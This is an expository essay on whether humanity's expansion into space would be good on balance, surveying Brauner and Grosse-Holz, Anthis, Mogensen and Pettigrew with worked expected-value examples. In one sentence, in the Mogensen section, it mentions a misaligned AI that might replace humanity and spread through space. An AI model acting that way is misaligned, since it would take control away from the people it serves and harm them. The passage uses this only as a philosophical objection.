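If most beings in a large future are digital, we can learn little about whether expansion would be good from how people, chickens and cod fare today. An overall answer also depends on guesses about what future people will want, what they will build and whom they will neglect. The few writers who have attempted one disagree, and some people doubt that an answer is possible.

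### Why Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tallied present welfare only to get a rough first idea of what humanity might spread. They couldn't tell whether the total was positive, and they would have had little faith in even a clear result as a guide to the future. Animals will probably become less numerous relative to people, since cheaper substitutes may replace farmed meat and wild populations have been shrinking. Genetic engineering might make people happier. Anyone who had tried the same exercise a few centuries ago would probably have got it wrong, perhaps by ignoring animals or by not knowing there was a universe to settle.

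So they turn from present lives to future intentions, comparing the goals of whoever controls the future with the goals we would have after ideal reflection, with better information and much more time to think. Future goals could be parallel to ours (wanting what we would want), anti-parallel (valuing exactly what we find terrible), or orthogonal (aimed at things we think don't matter either way). Anti-parallel goals seem very unlikely, because there are countless possible goals and few are the exact opposite of ours. If future people have powerful tools and use them deliberately, they should therefore create much more good than bad.

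Most of the danger comes from side effects, since future people might treat sentient machines as farmers now treat chickens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a little concern could outweigh a lot of indifference, because a mind designed to be happy might produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work. Suppose that of every 100 units of resources, 99 went to working minds, each unit producing −1 welfare, and one went to minds designed for happiness, producing +100. The total would be −99 + 100 = +1.

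They conclude that expansion has a positive expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) on most views that judge the future by its welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. The expected value would be negative on views that give suffering a lot of extra weight.

The title of their essay makes a different claim, that reducing the risk of extinction is good. One reason is that preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also prevents lesser catastrophes, which might leave the survivors with worse values and less cooperation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes is about half as valuable as avoiding extinction itself. This benefit would exist even if everyone stayed on Earth, so a pessimist about expansion can still want humanity to survive.

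The argument from intentions is weakest on side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that if nobody cares how sentient tools feel, the effects on them will tend towards neither good nor bad. But in factory farming, indifference to how chickens felt tended to make their lives worse, because space and comfort cost money. If comfort makes digital workers less productive, indifference will tend to make their lives worse too.

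### Anthis's list of arguments

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out many relevant arguments. He lists six arguments that the value of expansion is positive, six that it is negative and eleven that could go either way. The table pairs the positive and negative arguments by subject.

| Subject | Reason to expect a good future | Reason to expect a bad one |
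|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | People have done enormous harm to each other and to animals |
| Intentions | People want good more than bad, and technology helps them get it | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism | Selection tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Most beings that can feel may be able to protect themselves | Most of them may be powerless |
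| Dealings between groups | Cooperation usually benefits everyone involved | Threatening to create suffering can be effective |
| Limits of progress | Future beings may discover moral truths and act on them | People with great wealth can still be very unhappy |

Several of these arguments are weaker than they look. Ng's proof no longer supports the claim that selection produces more suffering than happiness. Unhappiness among the rich shows that wealth may not improve lives much, but it doesn't show that their lives are bad, a point Anthis makes himself.

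Of the eleven arguments that could go either way, the one about complexity is the most damaging to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case. A good future might need freedom, knowledge, friendship and pleasure together, while terrible pain is bad by itself. If so, people whose goals are unrelated to creating good or bad things would create bad things by accident much more often than good ones. A hedonist can reply that pleasure is as simple as pain, so the objection depends on which theory of welfare is right.

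Anthis scored each argument for its strength, and the scores added up to −7. When he treated each extra point as a doubling of strength, so that a score of 10 counts as 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, the total was −410. The choice of scale can also change the sign of the total. For example, three arguments at +4 and one at −9 add up to +3 on the ordinary scale and 3 × 16 − 512 = −464 on the doubling scale.

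Across different methods and different people's scores, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative about 40% of the time, and weakly positive about 30% of the time. It was almost never highly positive. Anthis concludes that the expected value of expansion is not highly positive, and that people should work on improving the quality of future lives before trying to increase their number.

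Those percentages show how much the total varies between methods, not how likely the future is to be bad. The scores measure how persuasive each argument is, not how much welfare is at stake, so there is no reason to expect their sum to have the same sign as the expected value. Anthis himself warns readers not to put much trust in the numbers. He is more convincing when he argues that a highly positive value needs better support than it has had.

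Critics of Anthis's essay have said little about its arguments. Oliver Sourbut disputed the claim that most people working on extinction risk had never considered the question, saying that about 70% of the AI-risk researchers he had discussed it with were familiar with it. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* also stresses how bad the future could be, but its authors had committed to the critical side before they began, so their pessimism adds little evidence.

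### Whether anyone can know

*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, an essay replying to Tomasik, argues for agnosticism about whether wild lives are good or bad overall, on the grounds that no one can show either.

Tomasik had described a zebra that lions took about six minutes to kill. The essay assumes a zebra lives for 25 years. For the death to outweigh an otherwise happy life of that length, each of the six minutes would have to be about 2.2 million times as bad as an average minute was good. For an animal that lives 1.15 years and takes an hour to die, the ratio would still be about 10,000. We can learn little from these figures about animals that die soon after hatching, but the essay's main argument doesn't depend on the figures.

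That argument is about intensity. Two people could know everything biologists have learned about zebras and still disagree about how intense a zebra's pains are compared with its pleasures. The essay contrasts this with guessing which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water, where people can weigh the containers and learn to guess better. Nobody can check a guess about a zebra's pain this way, so nobody has reason to trust their own guesses. Comparing species is harder still, because even if we knew that mammals had good lives and insects had bad ones, we would need to know how much each insect's suffering added to the total.

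In a reply to the essay, Tomasik said he doesn't think there is an objective fact about how intense an experience is. He thinks people have to choose a measure, and that this is partly a moral choice. The essayist answered that this undermines Tomasik's own claim that suffering predominates, which can't be a fact if there is no fact about intensity. Tomasik could still say that suffering predominates by the measure he finds most compelling, but someone with different values need not agree.

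"Unprovable" is too strong, though. The essay accepts, based on their living conditions, that factory-farmed chickens probably have miserable lives, although nobody can measure a chicken's misery either. We could draw a similar conclusion about a fish larva if it spent most of its conscious life starving, and biologists can find out how long starvation takes. Agnosticism is much easier to defend for lives that mix good and bad, for totals across many species, and for digital minds, about which there is hardly any evidence.

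### A 50% credence and no credence at all

An agnostic might think expansion is as likely to be good as bad, or might assign no probability either way. These two positions can lead to different decisions.

Suppose expansion would be worth either +100 or −100. Someone with a 50% credence in each outcome calculates an expected value of zero, so a guaranteed extra benefit of +1 would lead them to favor expansion. Someone else thinks that any probability of a good outcome between 20% and 80% is equally defensible. Their expected value ranges from −60 to +60, and the extra benefit only shifts that range to between −59 and +61, so they still can't tell whether to favor expansion.

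A 50% credence that expansion would be good is a claim that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, and ignorance alone doesn't show that. A coin's past tosses can support a 50% credence in heads, but nobody has a record of how settled planets turned out.

People who can't defend any single probability could follow a cautious rule and judge expansion by its worst defensible figure, here −59, which means rejecting it. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best on at least one defensible probability, so it allows both expanding and not expanding. People who are agnostic therefore can't simply treat expansion as neutral and choose whatever is convenient.

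### Mogensen on the value of survival

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) is less sceptical about probabilities. It assumes that a rational person assigns a precise probability to every possible future. But it shows that even someone who knew what the future would contain might not know whether it was better than extinction, because theories of value conflict and some don't clearly imply an answer.

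On one such theory, creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is neutral. The theory seems to imply that humanity should die out, but Mogensen uses three possible worlds to argue that it doesn't.

| World | Welfare of the first person | Welfare of the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B differs from A only by a neutral addition, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though the first person has lost a point. The only other change is the addition of someone with a good life, so that addition has cancelled out the loss. Similarly, the happy lives on a new planet could cancel out the badness of the miserable ones. Mogensen adds that Benatar overlooks this possibility when he infers that a life with any pain in it is worse than never existing.

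Neutral additions can cancel out gains too. Suppose B gives the two people 6 and 1, and C gives them 5 each. C is not better than A, because it only adds the second person, which is neutral. But C is better than B, so B can't be better than A, even though the first person has one point more in B than in A. On this theory, a planet of happy settlers might be neither better nor worse than an empty one, even if there were other reasons to want people there.

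Mogensen also discusses the view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as one might want to preserve a great painting. He doubts that humanity deserves this attitude, given how much harm it has done. Even if it does, the view supports keeping humanity in existence but not making the population as large as possible.

Uncertainty about which theory is right can make someone more pessimistic. Suppose a person has 60% confidence in the total view and 40% in a critical-level view with a threshold of 10. If they average the two, they will act roughly as if the threshold were 0.4 × 10 = 4. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory of this type with a threshold below zero, so averaging can push the threshold above zero but not below it. MacAskill's low but positive threshold is a compromise of this kind.

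### How rare futures can decide the result

An invented example shows how much an overall estimate can depend on unlikely outcomes. Suppose there are only three possible futures. In the most likely one, settlers make copies of Earth. In another, people design minds that have very good lives. In the third, they create huge numbers of minds and neglect or exploit them.

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
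|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Earth | 90% | +1 or −1 | +0.9 or −0.9 |
| Designed good lives | 6% | +1,000 | +60 |
| Neglected or exploited minds | 4% | −1,000 | −40 |

The expected value is 20.9 if copies of Earth are good and 19.1 if they are bad. Copies of Earth are by far the most likely result, but anything ecologists and pollsters could discover about present lives would change the total by less than a tenth. Swapping the 6% and 4% probabilities would make the total about −20, and nobody can estimate such probabilities to within two percentage points. If the probability of each extreme could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the expected value could be anywhere from about −90 to +90.

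Whether the total is positive also depends on how much weight suffering gets. If each unit of harm to exploited minds counts three times as much as a unit of good in the designed lives, the total is 60 − 120 = −60, leaving out the small contribution from copies of Earth. The total is zero when the weight is about 1.5.

Copies of Earth matter more to the total if digital minds might not be sentient. Suppose the two extreme futures have the values in the table if digital minds are sentient, and are worth zero otherwise. If the chance of sentience is 4.5%, the extremes together contribute 0.045 × 20 = 0.9, the same as good copies of Earth. If the chance is lower, the total is positive or negative depending on whether present lives are good.

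Published models can have the same structure. Mogensen discusses one from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which measures value in years of very good human life. It gives a probability of nearly 99% to a mediocre future worth 10<sup>11</sup>, 1 in 100,000 to a long and happy future worth 10<sup>19</sup>, and 1 in 10 million to a long and miserable one worth −10<sup>19</sup>. Extinction this century accounts for the remaining 1% and is worth 10<sup>4</sup>. The long happy future contributes 10<sup>14</sup> to the expected value and the long miserable one −10<sup>12</sup>. The mediocre future is almost certain, but it contributes only about 10<sup>11</sup>, or 0.1% of the total.

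Pettigrew argues that we should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One way to do this is to square the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The chance of the long happy future then counts as 1 in 10 billion, and its contribution drops to 10<sup>9</sup>. Squaring the chance of avoiding the long miserable future roughly doubles the weight on that future. The total becomes about −1.9 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so extinction is better by this rule.

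Mogensen objects that extinction is also a gamble, because a misaligned AI might replace us and spread through space. He also objects that life elsewhere may already contain enormous happiness or misery. He adds to the model a 20% chance of such happiness and a 20% chance of such misery, each a million times as large as anything humans could cause. Survival then ranks above extinction even if the probabilities are raised to the 21st power instead of squared, because humanity's fate hardly changes how risky the whole universe is. But it would be strange if our willingness to risk creating misery here depended on what was happening in distant galaxies, so this result may be evidence of a fault in the rule rather than a reason for confidence.

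### Waiting before an irreversible step

Humanity could keep its options open and let later generations, who may know more, decide whether to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this has fairly little value. To call off a harmful expansion, future people would have to recognise the harm, care enough to give up the profits and coordinate so well that nobody launched anyway. People like that would probably have expanded humanely. Most of the suffering would come from indifferent or malicious rulers, who wouldn't call off the expansion.

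In the example with three futures, preventing every case of neglected or exploited minds would be worth 40. If the people in charge of those futures would call them off only one time in 20, the option to do so would be worth 2. The option's value was also modest in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, at 0.07 when they were 90% confident that the future's value lay between −0.9 and +0.9.

Anthis adds that the usual argument is circular because it assumes that our descendants will choose well, which is what the pessimist doubts. He also points out that an advanced civilisation would be hard to stop, especially after it has sent out self-replicating probes.

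These objections apply to relying on the wisdom of distant generations. They do much less to weaken the case for postponing irreversible steps now, such as seeding planets with microbes, because we would be the ones holding back. If we couldn't stop the process later, that is a reason not to start it. We would also lose little by waiting, unless civilisation collapses in the meantime.

Suppose that waiting a century raised the chance of never expanding by one percentage point. In the example, this would lower the expected value, which is about 20, by 0.2. If research during that century reduced the chance of neglected or exploited minds from 4% to 3.9%, and the chance of copies of Earth rose by the same amount, the expected value would rise by about 1. So delay would be worthwhile even if it improved people's decisions only slightly. But waiting would make things worse if someone used the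 century to gain permanent control, or if concern for animals and digital minds declined.

Agnostics have a similar reason to wait. Someone whose expected value for expansion ranges from −60 to +60 can't conclude that it is a mistake, but they can point out that better evidence might narrow the range and that seeding a planet would remove the choice before that evidence arrives.

### Improving lives before multiplying them

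Anthis separates risks to the number of future beings from risks to the quality of their lives. In the example, doubling the size of every future would raise the expected value from about 20 to about 40. Moving one percentage point of probability from exploited minds to designed good lives would also raise it to about 40, since 70 − 30 = 40.

The two strategies have opposite effects if the optimist is wrong about how much weight suffering deserves. If suffering counts three times as much, doubling the size of every future lowers the total from −60 to −120, because adding lives helps only when the total is already positive. Shifting the single percentage point raises the total to 70 − 90 = −20, and it would raise the total whichever weight is correct.

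MacAskill also favours quality in his recent work on "better futures". In one example, the future's value is the product of ten factors, each at 90% of its best level. Bringing one factor to 100% would raise the future from 35% to 39% of its potential. But because every factor is positive, the example leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Making a good future better and preventing a terrible one may require different work, such as moral philosophy for the first and legal protection for digital minds for the second.

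Anthis recommends research on digital minds, cooperation between powerful AI systems, and extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. Improving the quality of the future can be as urgent as preventing extinction, because early decisions about advanced AI might determine, for a very long time, whose interests count. If those decisions exclude most sentient beings, postponing space settlement will not be enough to protect them.
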